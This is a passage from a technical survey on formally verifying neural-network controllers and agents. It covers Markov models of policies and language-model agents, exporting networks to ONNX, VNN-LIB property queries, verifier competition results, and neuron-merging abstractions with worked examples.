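where $\varphi_l(U)$ is 1 if the run obeys rule $l$ and 0 otherwise, $\lambda_l$ is the weight of the rule, and $C$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Runs that obey every rule keep their relative probabilities, while a run that breaks rule $l$ loses a factor of $e^{\lambda_l}$. The last step is to estimate a new reward from $Q$. A reward built from a few features may not be able to reproduce $Q$, so the policy it leads to needs a check of its own.

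The case study uses a simpler problem, in which a car has to overtake a van. States S0 to S4 are positions in the right lane, S5 to S9 are positions in the left lane, and S10 stands for leaving the road or failing to return to the right lane in time. The car hits the van in S2, and S4 is the goal. In each position the car can move forward, left or right. From one expert demonstration, Ghosh and colleagues learned reward weights of 0.38 for the lane, 0.29 for the distance from the nearest unsafe state and 1.21 for being at the goal. The best policy under this reward moves forward in S1 and hits the van. They then looked for the smallest change in the weights that makes moving left more valuable than moving forward in S1. This raised the weight on distance from 0.29 to 0.39, and the new policy moves left in S1.

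The unrepaired policy, as printed, never reaches S1 from the starting position, S0, where it moves left. In the expert's run, a move left from S1 leads to S6 and a move right from S8 leads to S3, so a move left from S0 should lead to S5. The policy then goes forward through S6, S7 and S8 to S9 and moves right to S4. A check of the constraint "the car never reaches S2" from S0 would therefore have passed before the repair. The repaired policy follows the same route as far as S8, then returns to the right lane one position earlier.

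The repair could still be useful, because the car might start in S1 or a failed lane change might leave it there. In the lane-change chain, 11 per cent of moves to the left fail. But the verdict "unsafe" requires either a constraint on every possible starting state or a model that includes failed manoeuvres, and the case study specifies neither. Of the repairs discussed here, this one can be deployed most directly, because the repaired policy can replace the old one in the car. Its safety on the road still depends on whether the real car moves between positions as the model assumes.

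### What point estimates and states leave out

All these checks treat the estimated probabilities as exact. The lane-change chain met its three-step deadline with probability 0.9983, but this figure depends on the estimated 0.10 probability that a car still in its lane at the same speed stays that way for another step. If the true value of that estimate is above 0.43 and the other estimates are unchanged, the probability of meeting the deadline falls below the required 0.99.

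Data from 200 drives would not be enough to establish the constraint, because only about seven cars would reach this state. Suppose the records contain eight steps from it, and the car stays put in one of them. The estimated probability of staying put is then 0.125 and the constraint passes, but the upper 95 per cent confidence limit is 0.47. The model checker still reports a probability to four decimal places despite this uncertainty. Interval Markov models, which a later section covers, use the whole range of plausible probabilities in the calculation. Long waits make the result less reliable because small errors in each transition add up, as in the earlier example of the waiting system.

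The choice of states loses information that more data can't recover. The state "moving to left lane" covers both a car five metres behind the truck and a car fifty metres behind it. Suppose half the recorded cars were close and failed to complete the lane change 22 per cent of the time, while the distant ones always succeeded. Even with unlimited data, the chain would give a failure rate of 11 per cent for both groups, which is wrong for each.

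### Querying a policy in a known environment

The tool COOL-MC queries a trained policy instead of estimating its choices, and the user supplies a decision process as a model of the environment. Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022) built the tool on the model checker Storm, which calls the policy's network while constructing the Markov chain.

This chain represents the policy exactly. Sampling the behaviour of the earlier controller, which accelerates towards an obstacle on one sensor reading in a billion, would almost certainly miss the fault, but the chain includes it whenever that reading is a reachable state of the environment model. Researchers can also alter the network and check again. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, a 2026 paper, removes one input feature at a time from a treatment policy and recomputes the patient's probability of survival,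 which shows how much the policy relies on each feature.

The number of states is one limit on this method, since ten features with ten possible values each give ten billion combinations. Restricting the chain to states that the policy can reach often reduces the number greatly, but the method cannot handle a controller that reads camera images unless someone first replaces the images with a short list of features.

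The environment model also limits what the check can establish. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking as an Oracle* (Gross et al., 2026) gives the example of a slippery grid on which the action "right" reaches the intended tile with probability 0.8 and otherwise sends the agent sideways. Suppose a policy has to pass five tiles beside a hazard, and half of the sideways slips lead into it. The agent gets past safely with probability $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. If the real floor is more slippery and the agent slides into the hazard with probability 0.15 per step, the true probability is $0.85^5 \approx 0.44$. Querying the policy can't reveal this difference, because the policy makes the same choices in both cases. The sepsis paper likewise warns that policies verified on its model may not transfer directly to real clinical settings.

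The approach extends to language models under the strong restriction that each choice depends only on the current state. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a language model as such a memoryless policy in a known decision process and checks the resulting chain in Storm. Most language-model agents also use the record of what they have done so far. To describe such an agent exactly, the state would have to include that record, and the number of possible records grows exponentially with their length.

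The same growth occurs when checking generated text. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) treats text generation as a Markov chain and checks formulas over a limited number of steps. If each state is the text so far and each next word has five candidates, there are almost ten million possible texts after ten words.

### Markov models of language-model agents

For an agent that uses tools over many steps, there is usually no environment model to explore, so researchers have gone back to estimating chains from recorded runs. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, use such a chain to predict safety violations while an agent is running. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) uses one to estimate how reliably an agent finishes its tasks. Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, aim to make an agent's strategy understandable to people.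 The three differ most in where the chain's states come from.

| Work | How the states arise | Runs behind each chain |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Experts write conditions, and a state records which of them are true | 30 |
| *Measuring the Unmeasurable* | An algorithm clusters steps with similar features, such as tool type or error code | 200 in its main test, all synthetic |
| Lopez-Miguel and colleagues | A language model labels each step, and an algorithm infers states from the sequences of labels | 20 |

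One of Wang and colleagues' examples is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Its states combine three conditions: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether the time limit has passed. A robot that has been away for one minute is therefore in the same state as one that has been away for nine, and both have the same risk in the chain. For traffic laws with deadlines, they add a countdown to the state, which solves this problem but makes the chain larger.

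Plain counting gives probability zero to transitions that never occur in the data. For household tasks, Wang and colleagues instead add one imaginary occurrence of every transition that experts consider possible. This works poorly in driving, where a car can stay in one state for thousands of steps. After 1,000 recorded steps without a collision, adding one imaginary collision gives a collision probability of about 0.001 per step, or nearly 10 per cent over ten seconds of driving (100 steps). For driving, Wang and colleagues went back to plain counts, which give a collision that was never recorded probability zero. In both cases, the probability of the rarest and worst event depends on a counting convention.

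Thirty runs are also far fewer than Wang and colleagues' own statistical analysis requires. For the household tasks, they would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs to estimate the probability of a violation to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. Even that accuracy would be too low to check whether a constraint with a threshold of 0.99 is met. They say that they did not set out to certify the models, and that their statistical bounds don't cover errors from a poor choice of states.

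The chain is still useful as an alarm. Without it, the household agent behaved unsafely in 40.6 per cent of runs and completed 59.4 per cent of its tasks. When the monitor warned the agent as soon as the estimated probability of staying safe fell below 0.9, unsafe behaviour dropped to 14.1 per cent and completion to 47.7 per cent. In driving, the number of false alarms depended heavily on the threshold. No safe drives set off the alarm at a threshold of 0.3, but 75 per cent did at 0.5.

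A Markov chain also assumes that the current state contains everything relevant from the past. Suppose an agent retries a failing tool until it works. In half of its tasks each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9, and in the other half with probability 0.1. A chain with a single "retry" state pools all the attempts and estimates a success rate of 0.18. It predicts that 0.26 per cent of tasks will still be unfinished after 30 attempts, but the true figure is 2.1 per cent, eight times as many. The chain underestimates this because its state doesn't record how many attempts have already failed, and a long series of failures indicates that the task is hard.

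*Measuring the Unmeasurable* includes two tests for this kind of failure. One compares the chain with a version that remembers the last two states, and the other compares predicted and observed times to success. A chain that fails either test should not be used. On 15 artificial data sets in which the next step depended on the previous two, the comparison of success times passed every chain, while the comparison with the longer memory rejected all of them. The tests improve on assuming the Markov property, though neither is aimed at rare dangerous events.

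In the paper's main test, the fitted chains predicted the share of tasks finished by each step to within 0.053 on runs not used for fitting. But the runs came from seven artificial Markov chains with some noise added, so they had the Markov property by construction. The result supports the fitting procedure but doesn't show whether real agents have that property. The paper notes that any mapping to states merges differences in memory, tool state and context, and that no single mapping is the right one.

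Lopez-Miguel and colleagues relax the assumption by letting an algorithm, Alergia, learn from the runs some of the history that a state must record. A language model first replaces each action and its result with a pair of general labels. Alergia then arranges the labelled runs in a tree and merges points from which the runs continue in similar ways. Two steps with the same labels can remain separate states if what tends to follow them differs. In the retry example, the first and fifth attempts could become separate states, given enough runs.

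The labels deliberately leave out low-level detail such as the exact command, so a constraint about a particular command can't be checked on the resulting chain unless that command has its own label. The language model may also label a step wrongly, and the algorithm would treat the mistake as the agent's behaviour. With 20 runs per chain, the probability estimates are also rough. In a security-testing exercise on a practice machine, the agent finished the task immediately after a decisive discovery in 30 per cent of cases. If that means 6 out of 20, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 12 to 54 per cent. This is precise enough to show an engineer that the agent often takes unnecessary steps, which is the sort of question the method is meant to answer, but not to decide whether the agent meets a trust constraint with a threshold in that range.

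## Exporting a trained network to a verifier

Network verifiers work on the network's own arithmetic, so they need a file with its weights and every operation between input and output. A Markov model of a controller instead records how often one situation follows another.

For example, a car might use a small classifier to decide when to brake. Its inputs are the distance to the car ahead, the speed at which the gap is closing, and whether the other car's brake lights are on. Its outputs are scores for "brake" and "keep speed". The network consists of, in order, a linear layer with 16 units, batch normalisation, a ReLU step that replaces negative values with zero, dropout, and a second linear layer. Separate Python code divides the distance by 100 metres and the closing speed by 50 metres per second before the network runs, and picks the action with the higher score afterwards.

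### Choosing the weights and the mode

Training saves many versions of the weights, and the engineer has to choose which one to export. Some training code also keeps a running average of the weights, which often performs better than the latest values. If the car uses the averaged weights and the engineer exports the latest ones, the proof will be about a network that never drives the car. No error message will appear, because both sets of weights have the same shape. The engineer can avoid this by exporting from the same file that the car loads and recording its checksum.

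PyTorch and similar libraries run a network in one of two modes. In training mode, dropout sets randomly chosen units to zero, and batch normalisation rescales each unit using the mean and variance of the current batch of examples. In inference mode, dropout does nothing, and batch normalisation uses a fixed mean and variance recorded during training. The deployed network runs in inference mode, so the export has to use it too. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) lists the wrong mode among the ordinary bugs that can change the property a verifier checks while the program still runs normally.

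### Folding batch normalisation

For a unit whose linear layer outputs $z$, batch normalisation in inference mode computes

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}}+\beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the recorded mean and variance, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a learned scale and shift, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This step is linear, so the preceding layer can absorb it. A unit with weights $W$ and bias $b$ gets the new values

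$$W' = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}}\,W, \qquad b' = \frac{\gamma\,(b-\mu)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}}+\beta,$$

and the verifier has one operator fewer to handle.

Suppose a unit computes $z = 4x+1$ from the scaled closing speed $x$, with $\mu = 2$, $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$. If we ignore $\varepsilon$, the folded unit computes $8x - 1.5$. At $x = 0.5$, the original unit gives $z = 3$ and then $(3-2)/0.5 + 0.5 = 2.5$, and the folded unit gives $4 - 1.5 = 2.5$.

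In training mode, the same unit's output for $x = 0.5$ depends on the rest of the batch. If the only other example is $x = 0.25$, the batch mean is 2.5, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the output is 1.5. If the other example is $x = 0.75$, the output is $-0.5$. A network exported in this mode would therefore differ from the classifier in the car.

Normalisation can be folded into the preceding layer only if nothing nonlinear comes between them. If the network applies ReLU before normalising, the normalisation has to be folded into the following layer instead. If the network uses averaged weights, the mean and variance recorded during training don't match them and must be recomputed, which usually takes another pass over the training data.

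### Converting to ONNX

An ONNX file contains a graph of operations, the stored weights, and the version of the operator set the graph uses (*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, 2025). The version matters because the operators change. By 2023, ONNX had released 18 operator sets, with 149 additions and 217 updates to existing operators (*Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters*, 2023).

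Many converters trace the model, running it once on an example input and recording the operations. George and colleagues warn that the graph can miss any part of the program that this run did not reach. Suppose the braking classifier's code returns "keep speed" immediately if the distance is zero, because the sensor reports zero when it detects no car. If the example input has a distance of 30 metres, the exported graph won't contain this check. A verifier could then prove that the network brakes at every distance from 0 to 20 metres, even though the real classifier returns "keep speed" at 0 metres.

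Tracing can also fix the size of the input. This is harmless for a classifier that always receives three numbers. But if a network is traced with ten sensor readings and the car later supplies twenty, a proof for ten readings does not cover the longer input.

When a verifier doesn't support an operator in the graph, people sometimes change the network to suit the verifier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes several examples among its benchmarks. One original system, a database index, used one network to choose which of several others to run. Verifiers could not easily handle this switch, so the benchmark's designers trained a single larger network to do the whole job. For vision transformers, designers replaced one kind of normalisation with another and cut the number of layers. These substitutes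 are reasonable for comparing verifiers, but a proof about a substitute doesn't apply to the original system without a further argument linking the two.

The Python code that scales the inputs also stays outside the file unless someone moves it in. This would be easy for the braking classifier, since dividing the distance by 100 is the same as multiplying its first-layer weights by 0.01. Resizing a camera image or looking up a word in a table is harder to express in a form that verifiers accept.

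### Converter faults and cheap checks

*Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* examined 200 past failures of the converters from PyTorch and TensorFlow to ONNX. The converter crashed in 112 of them (56 per cent) and produced a wrong model in 65 (33 per cent). About 74 per cent of the failures arose while the converter was translating individual operations. Wrong models are a greater risk to verification than crashes because they can go unnoticed and then pass verification. The counts are from 2023 and don't give a failure rate per conversion. They probably understate the share of wrong models, since users can only report the ones they notice.

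The simplest check is to run the original and the exported network on the same inputs and compare the scores. Differences of about one part in a million usually come from rounding, while a difference of 0.3 suggests a fault. This check often catches a mistranslated operator, or dropout left on in one network. It won't catch a mistake that affects both networks, such as loading the wrong checkpoint. The comparison should therefore run from raw sensor values to the chosen action, using the car's own code for one side.

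Even then, random inputs would almost certainly miss the shortcut at a distance of exactly zero. An engineer does better to read the code for branches and test an input on each side of every branch. They can also run the same input twice to detect leftover randomness, and replay every counterexample in the original program.

ONNX has a tool for checking whether a file is valid, but ONNX (2026) describes it as "best-effort", so passing the check is weak evidence that the file is valid. Even a valid file can contain the wrong weights.

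### What the exported graph means

Even a perfectly converted file may not define exactly what each operator computes. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of convolution, the basic operation of most image networks. In 2024, they found that the ONNX documentation defined the operator only as one that "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". This doesn't specify, for example, whether to reverse the filter before multiplying. With the input $(1, 2, 4)$ and the filter $(1, 0, -1)$, the result is $1 - 4 = -3$ without reversal and $-1 + 4 = 3$ with it. Mathematicians normally reverse the filter, but machine-learning libraries normally don't. People who write verifiers know the libraries' convention, but they have to learn it from sources other than the standard. For some other operators, the documentation refers readers to libraries such as NumPy and PyTorch. ONNX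 also doesn't specify the order in which a program adds numbers, which affects rounding.

A working group formed in 2024 is writing a safety-related profile of ONNX, a subset with precise definitions. The profile was unfinished in 2026, when Roy, Antony and colleagues noted in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the group had announced no release date. Jenn presented the group's aims and initial results in *SONNX*, a talk at a 2026 conference. Critical Software, a company in the group, had papers on formal definitions of operators and graphs accepted at 2026 verification conferences. For now, someone who needs a precise meaning for an exported network has to take it from a particular verifier or supply it separately.

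TorchLean, a system built by George and colleagues, represents neural networks as graphs in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. Each operator in a graph has a mathematical definition, and applying the operators in order defines what the graph computes. TorchLean uses the same graph to run the network, compute its gradients and prove bounds on its outputs. The size of each array is part of its type, so Lean rejects a network whose layers have incompatible sizes. Outside verifiers can supply bounds, but Lean accepts a bound only after checking it against the graph.

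A network written in TorchLean from the start needs no export step. For existing ONNX files, a Python script still translates the network and the property, and Lean does not check this translation, so a mistake there could go unnoticed. The proofs also do not cover TorchLean's fast numerical routines for GPUs.

The results so far are small. For a linear classifier of handwritten digits, Lean confirmed that 318 of 360 test images keep the correct label under small changes. Of 30 queries about a larger digit network, Lean proved 6 with its own bounds, while an outside tool found bounds for 13. Exact definitions can also be slow to run. One training step for a controller took about 0.015 seconds in Python and 1,212 seconds under TorchLean's exact model of 32-bit arithmetic.

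### Writing the property

The verifier also needs the property, usually in the query language VNN-LIB. Suppose the braking classifier must choose "brake" whenever the car ahead is within 20 metres and the gap is closing at 10 to 50 metres per second, whether or not the brake lights are on. In version 2.0 of the language, after a line that gives the version number, the query is:

```
(declare-network brakeNet
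  (declare-input  X real [1,3])
  (declare-output Y real [1,2]))
(assert (>= X[0,0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0,0] 0.2))
(assert (>= X[0,1] 0.2))
(assert (<= X[0,1] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[0,2] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0,2] 1.0))
(assert (<= Y[0,0] Y[0,1]))
```

The three inputs are the scaled distance, the scaled closing speed and the brake lights (0 for off, 1 for on). The last line describes a violation, in which the score for "brake" is no higher than the score for "keep speed". If the verifier returns "unsatisfiable", no such input exists, so the property holds.

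Small mistakes in the input constraints can make a proof worthless. Someone who forgets the scaling might write 10 and 50 as the limits for the closing speed, which would correspond to 500 to 2,500 metres per second. The network might well pass, but the proof would not cover real traffic. If someone swaps the limits on the distance, no input satisfies the constraints, and the verifier "proves" the property for any network. A simple precaution is to take a real situation the property should cover, run it through the car's own scaling code, and check that the result satisfies the input constraints.

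Roy and colleagues developed version 2.0 because the first version had no exact grammar or meaning, and different verifiers accepted incompatible variants of it. The new version requires a declared size and number type for every input and output, so a verifier can reject a query that doesn't fit the network. The type `real` lets the verifier ignore rounding. But the language matches inputs to the network by their order, so a query that swaps distance and speed can go undetected.

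A query can now involve two networks, which allows a stronger check of the export. After folding batch normalisation, an engineer could use a verifier to prove that the folded and unfolded networks agree within a small tolerance on the whole input region. Both networks must already be in ONNX, so this doesn't check the conversion from PyTorch.

Roy and colleagues' definitions work for any version of ONNX because they leave the network's meaning to be supplied separately. They give the query an exact meaning once the network has one, but they don't provide the missing definition of convolution. Roy and colleagues checked the standard's consistency in the proof assistant Agda.

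### The embedding gap

The three proofs from Cordeiro and colleagues connect the query's vectors to a claim about cars. Here $e$ scales the inputs, $u$ picks the action and $s$ is the surrounding program. In symbols, the proofs are

$$\Xi(f), \qquad \forall g:\ \Xi(g) \Rightarrow \Phi(u \circ g \circ e), \qquad \forall h:\ \Phi(h) \Rightarrow \Psi(s(h)).$$

| Property | For the braking classifier |
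|---|---|
| Network property $\Xi$ | For every vector in the query's ranges, the first score is higher than the second |
| Solution property $\Phi$ | Within 20 metres and closing at 10 to 50 metres per second, the decision is "brake" |
| Program property $\Psi$ | The car never hits the car ahead |

A network verifier handles the first proof. The second proof covers the scaling and the choice of action, and it holds for every network $g$ with the network property. An engineer who retrains the network has to repeat only the first proof, as long as the surrounding code stays the same.

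The third proof fails for this classifier. A car closing at 50 metres per second on another car 20 metres ahead, which is moving at constant speed, would have to brake at 62.5 metres per second squared to avoid a collision. Ordinary brakes can provide less than a fifth of that. The network could pass verification and the car would still crash, because the property requires braking too late. To fix this, the property has to require braking from further away at higher speeds.

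The embedding gap also shows up in the brake-light input. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of an input that means yes or no, encoded as 0 or 1. The query above allows everything from 0 to 1, including values such as 0.5 that have no meaning. Suppose that at some distance and speed, the score for "brake" exceeds the other score by

$$m(x) = 1 - 4x + 8\max(0,\,x-0.5),$$

where $x$ is the brake-light input. The margin is 1 with the lights off ($x=0$) and 1 with the lights on ($x=1$), so the car brakes in both cases. But at $x = 0.5$ the margin is $-1$, and the verifier returns this as a counterexample.

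The range from 0 to 1 is a sound abstraction because it includes both values $x$ can take, but a counterexample that relies on a value between them is spurious. The query could instead require $x$ to be exactly 0 or exactly 1, which adds little work for one input. With 20 such inputs, there are more than a million combinations, and Cordeiro and colleagues note that each extra alternative greatly increases the computation needed for verification. A sensible compromise is to start with ranges and split an input into its two values only when a counterexample depends on a value the input cannot take.

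Two languages translate properties written at a higher level into queries. In Vehicle, the user states the braking rule in metres and describes the scaling once, and the compiler converts 20 metres to 0.2. This would prevent the scaling mistake described earlier. Vehicle can also turn the property into a training objective, or export it to Agda for a proof about the whole program. Its types include array sizes, so it catches size mismatches before verification starts.

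CAISAR connects to many more verifiers than Vehicle does and lets several of them work on one problem. It also handles properties that involve several networks or a whole data set. Its types don't include array sizes, and Cordeiro and colleagues credit only Vehicle with addressing the embedding gap. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) describes how CAISAR translates networks into its own format, which covers only part of ONNX.

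Vehicle is the better choice when the main risk is an error in converting between real quantities and vectors, and CAISAR is better when a single verifier isn't enough. Both still require checking that the scaling in the specification matches the code in the car.

### What verifiers can handle now

Ladner and colleagues tested 13 verifiers in July 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, found a proof or a counterexample for 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track. The table shows its results on six kinds of network.

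| Network | Parameters | Queries settled |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Residual image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Convolutional networks, with many hard queries | not stated | 38 of 60 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

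The collision-avoidance queries originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools now solve all of them within a limit of about two minutes each.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network in the table has 138 million parameters, but some of its queries allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most of the network's behaviour fixed. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller but much harder to verify, because attention multiplies and rescales values in ways that are hard to bound tightly. Another benchmark contains networks rewritten to compute the same function but be harder to verify. The exported form of a network can therefore determine whether a proof succeeds.

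One tool, ACT, returned "proved" for all 200 transformer queries. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the competition can only detect a false proof if another tool finds a counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had already removed the images with easily found counterexamples. ACT also gave 10 incorrect answers on other benchmarks. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including the winner, which had one such case. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that a separate program can check, so that users don't have to trust the verifier.

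These results are far from covering large language models. A model with seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards, has about 90,000 times as many as the larger of the two vision transformers. A verifier also needs a precise set of inputs and a precise condition on the outputs, and nobody has written "the reply is not harmful" as a set of inequalities on a network's scores. And because the model produces a reply one token at a time, a property of the whole reply depends on running the network hundreds of times on its own output.

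Verifiers can check small components around a language model. The sentence classifiers in the table decide, for instance, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the classifier uses 30 of those numbers. The benchmark's designers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. The verifier checked whether the classifier gave the right answer everywhere in the box.

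The verifier proved the property for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. Each counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that may not correspond to any sentence, just as a brake light encoded as 0 for off and 1 for on never produces 0.5. The proofs cover only inputs inside the boxes, and a new rewording can fall outside them. Each proof also takes the language model's output as given, because the model that produces the numbers is not part of the verified network.

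## Simplified models with a proven link to the original

When a network is too hard to verify directly, one can build a smaller model, prove the property for that model, and prove separately that the result carries over to the original. Ordinary compression also makes networks smaller, but it is designed only to preserve accuracy and gives no proof that results carry over.

### Merging neurons

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, merge neurons in such a way that the smaller network's output is never below the original's. They work with ReLU networks that have a single output, and with properties of the form "the output never exceeds $c$". If $N$ is the original network and $\bar N$ the smaller one, then for every input $x$

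$$N(x) \le \bar N(x),$$

so a proof that $\bar N$ never exceeds $c$ also covers $N$. Many other properties take this form after adding a few neurons. For the braking classifier, the single output would be the score for "keep speed" minus the score for "brake", and the property is that it stays below zero.

A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show the merging rule. Write $R(z)$ for $\max(0,z)$, and let both inputs lie between 0 and 1:

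$$N(x) = R(x_1 - 2x_2) + R(4x_1 - x_2).$$

The merged neuron takes the larger of the two weights on each input, which are 4 for $x_1$ and $-1$ for $x_2$. Its outgoing weight is the sum of the two old ones, $1 + 1 = 2$. This gives

$$\bar N(x) = 2R(4x_1 - x_2).$$

Because the inputs are never negative, the merged neuron's value is at least as large as that of either old neuron, and so is its contribution to the output. At $x = (1,0)$ the original network returns 5 and the merged one returns 8. (Values that come out of a ReLU layer are never negative either, but raw inputs that can be negative have to be shifted first.)

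The rule works only if raising the two neurons' values also raises the output. If it lowers the output, the merged neuron's value must be no larger than either of theirs, so it takes the smaller weights instead. In a deep network, a single neuron can raise the output along one path and lower it along another, so Elboher and colleagues first split each hidden neuron into up to four copies with the same inputs. They sort the copies by the sign of their outgoing weights and by whether they raise or lower the output. The split doesn't change what the network computes, and afterwards any two neurons of the same kind in the same layer can be merged.

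The preparation can expand a network from 300 hidden neurons to 1,200 before any merging starts. Merging as much as possible then leaves at most four neurons in each hidden layer.

### Removing a spurious counterexample

A very small network often overestimates the output too much to prove anything. If we add a third neuron, $R(2x_1 - 3x_2)$, to the example, also with an outgoing weight of 1, merging all three gives $3R(4x_1 - x_2)$. If the property is that the output never exceeds 9.5, the verifier returns the counterexample $(1,0)$, where the merged network outputs 12. The original network outputs $1 + 4 + 2 = 7$ for the same input, so the counterexample is spurious.

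Refinement splits one of the original neurons off again. To choose it, Elboher and colleagues multiply two differences for each original neuron: how far its weight is from the merged weight, and how far its value at the counterexample is from the merged neuron's value. The products here are $3 \times 3 = 9$ for the first neuron, 0 for the second and $2 \times 2 = 4$ for the third. Splitting off the first neuron gives

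$$R(x_1 - 2x_2) + 2R(4x_1 - x_2),$$

which returns $1 + 8 = 9$ at $(1,0)$. Both terms are at their largest there, so the output never exceeds 9, and the property holds for the original network. The proof needed two neurons instead of three. Splitting off the third neuron would have given $2 + 8 = 10$ at $(1,0)$, and the verifier would have returned the same counterexample again.

Each refinement keeps the network's output at or above the original's. If verification is inconclusive on every coarser network, refinement eventually restores the original function, so the process terminates as long as the verifier does.

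### What merging gains

Elboher and colleagues added their method to the verifier Marabou and tested it on 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each query had a 20-hour time limit. The median times cover only the queries that Marabou solved both with and without the method.

| Queries | Solved by Marabou alone | Solved with merging | Median time, Marabou alone | Median time, with merging |
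|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, on two properties of the system | 35 | 58 | 63,671 s | 1,045 s |
| 900, on robustness to small input changes | 893 | 805 | 15.07 s | 0.026 s |

On the first set, the verifier ran about 60 times faster with merging and solved 23 more queries. On the second set, it was even faster on the queries it solved, but it failed on 95 queries, compared with 7 for Marabou alone. The medians exclude these failures. Neither version is better on both sets, so it makes sense to run both in parallel and stop when one finishes.

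Size alone doesn't explain the gain. In the first set, the networks on which merging settled a query had 385 neurons on average, more than the original 310, because of the initial splitting. Elboher and colleagues suggest that they were still easier to verify because many of the original neurons stayed merged. Merging as much as possible and refining afterwards was nearly always faster than stopping before the network became too coarse, although they had expected the opposite.

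The comparison is with a 2019 verifier. Today's tools are much faster on the standard collision-avoidance queries, so these results don't show how much merging would help them.

### Merging by range

Later methods choose neurons by their behavior rather than the signs of their weights. *DeepAbstract* (2020) groups neurons that give similar values on a sample of inputs to form a smaller network, then transfers verification results from that network to the original. Because the grouping relies on those inputs, the transfer needs a separate justification.

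A construction by Ladner and Althoff removes neurons and keeps its guarantee by accounting for the range of values they could take. Suppose one neuron's value stays between 0.98 and 1 over the whole input region in the query, and another's stays between 0.97 and 1. If a neuron in the next layer adds twice the first value and three times the second, the two contribute between $2 \times 0.98 + 3 \times 0.97 = 4.87$ and 5. The method deletes both neurons and adds the interval $[4.87, 5]$ to the next neuron's bias, the constant in its sum. The smaller network then returns a range for each output, and this range contains the original network's output for every input in the region. If every value in these ranges is safe, the original network is also safe on that region.

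This construction bounds the output from both sides, doesn't require splitting into four kinds, and works for activation functions other than ReLU. But the ranges hold only for one input region, so a query about another region needs a new abstraction.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2025) uses a merged network to find which inputs are enough to determine a decision. Suppose the braking classifier chooses "brake", and fixing the distance and closing speed guarantees this choice whatever the brake lights do. Those two inputs are then a *sufficient explanation* of the decision. Any set of inputs that is sufficient for the merged network is provably sufficient for the original. A set that isn't sufficient for the merged network may still be sufficient for the original, so the merged network has to be refined to find out.

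Here a coarse abstraction leads to explanations that are correct but longer than necessary. As refinement makes the network larger, the explanation gets shorter, and a user can stop refining once it is short enough. In experiments, the method found smaller explanations in less time than earlier verification-based methods. Bassan and colleagues also checked explanations from faster heuristic methods and found that most were not sufficient.

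Merging adds software that could contain bugs, and the 2026 competition showed that verifiers already make mistakes. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, propose a two-part proof that a separate program could check. One part shows that the merged network has the property, which Marabou can already document. The other shows that the merged network's ranges include every output of the original, which no earlier method formally proved. The algorithm writes a proof only after an ordinary verifier has found that the property holds, so it spends no time writing proofs during unsuccessful rounds of refinement. Smaller networks should also have shorter proofs, but the work is preliminary and leaves the evaluation for later.

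### Proofs guided by an account of how the network works

A different way to make a proof shorter is to find out how the network computes its answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover the algorithm that a network has learned from its weights. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used such an account to prove lower bounds on a network's accuracy. (This is a different Gross from the developer of COOL-MC.)

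They trained 151 small transformers, identical except for their random seeds, to return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one layer with a single attention head, the component that decides how much weight each number in the sequence receives. On average the models are right on 99.92 per cent of sequences. There are only $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences, so this figure can be proved by running the models on all of them. With ten numbers instead of four, there would be about $10^{18}$ sequences, too many for this to be practical.

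The models attend more to larger numbers, giving each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by 1. They then copy whatever they attend to, which is nearly always the largest number. A third component, which passes the last number in the sequence straight to the output, has little effect on the result.

Gross and colleagues used this account to write 102 proof strategies. Their first major shortcut was to prove that a model of this kind is right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler sequences made from the same numbers. The simpler sequences contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. A proof therefore only has to check triples of numbers, and it can reuse many intermediate results. Other strategies consider only pairs.

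| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations (approximate) | Accuracy proved, averaged over the models |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check triples | 34 million | 95.3% |
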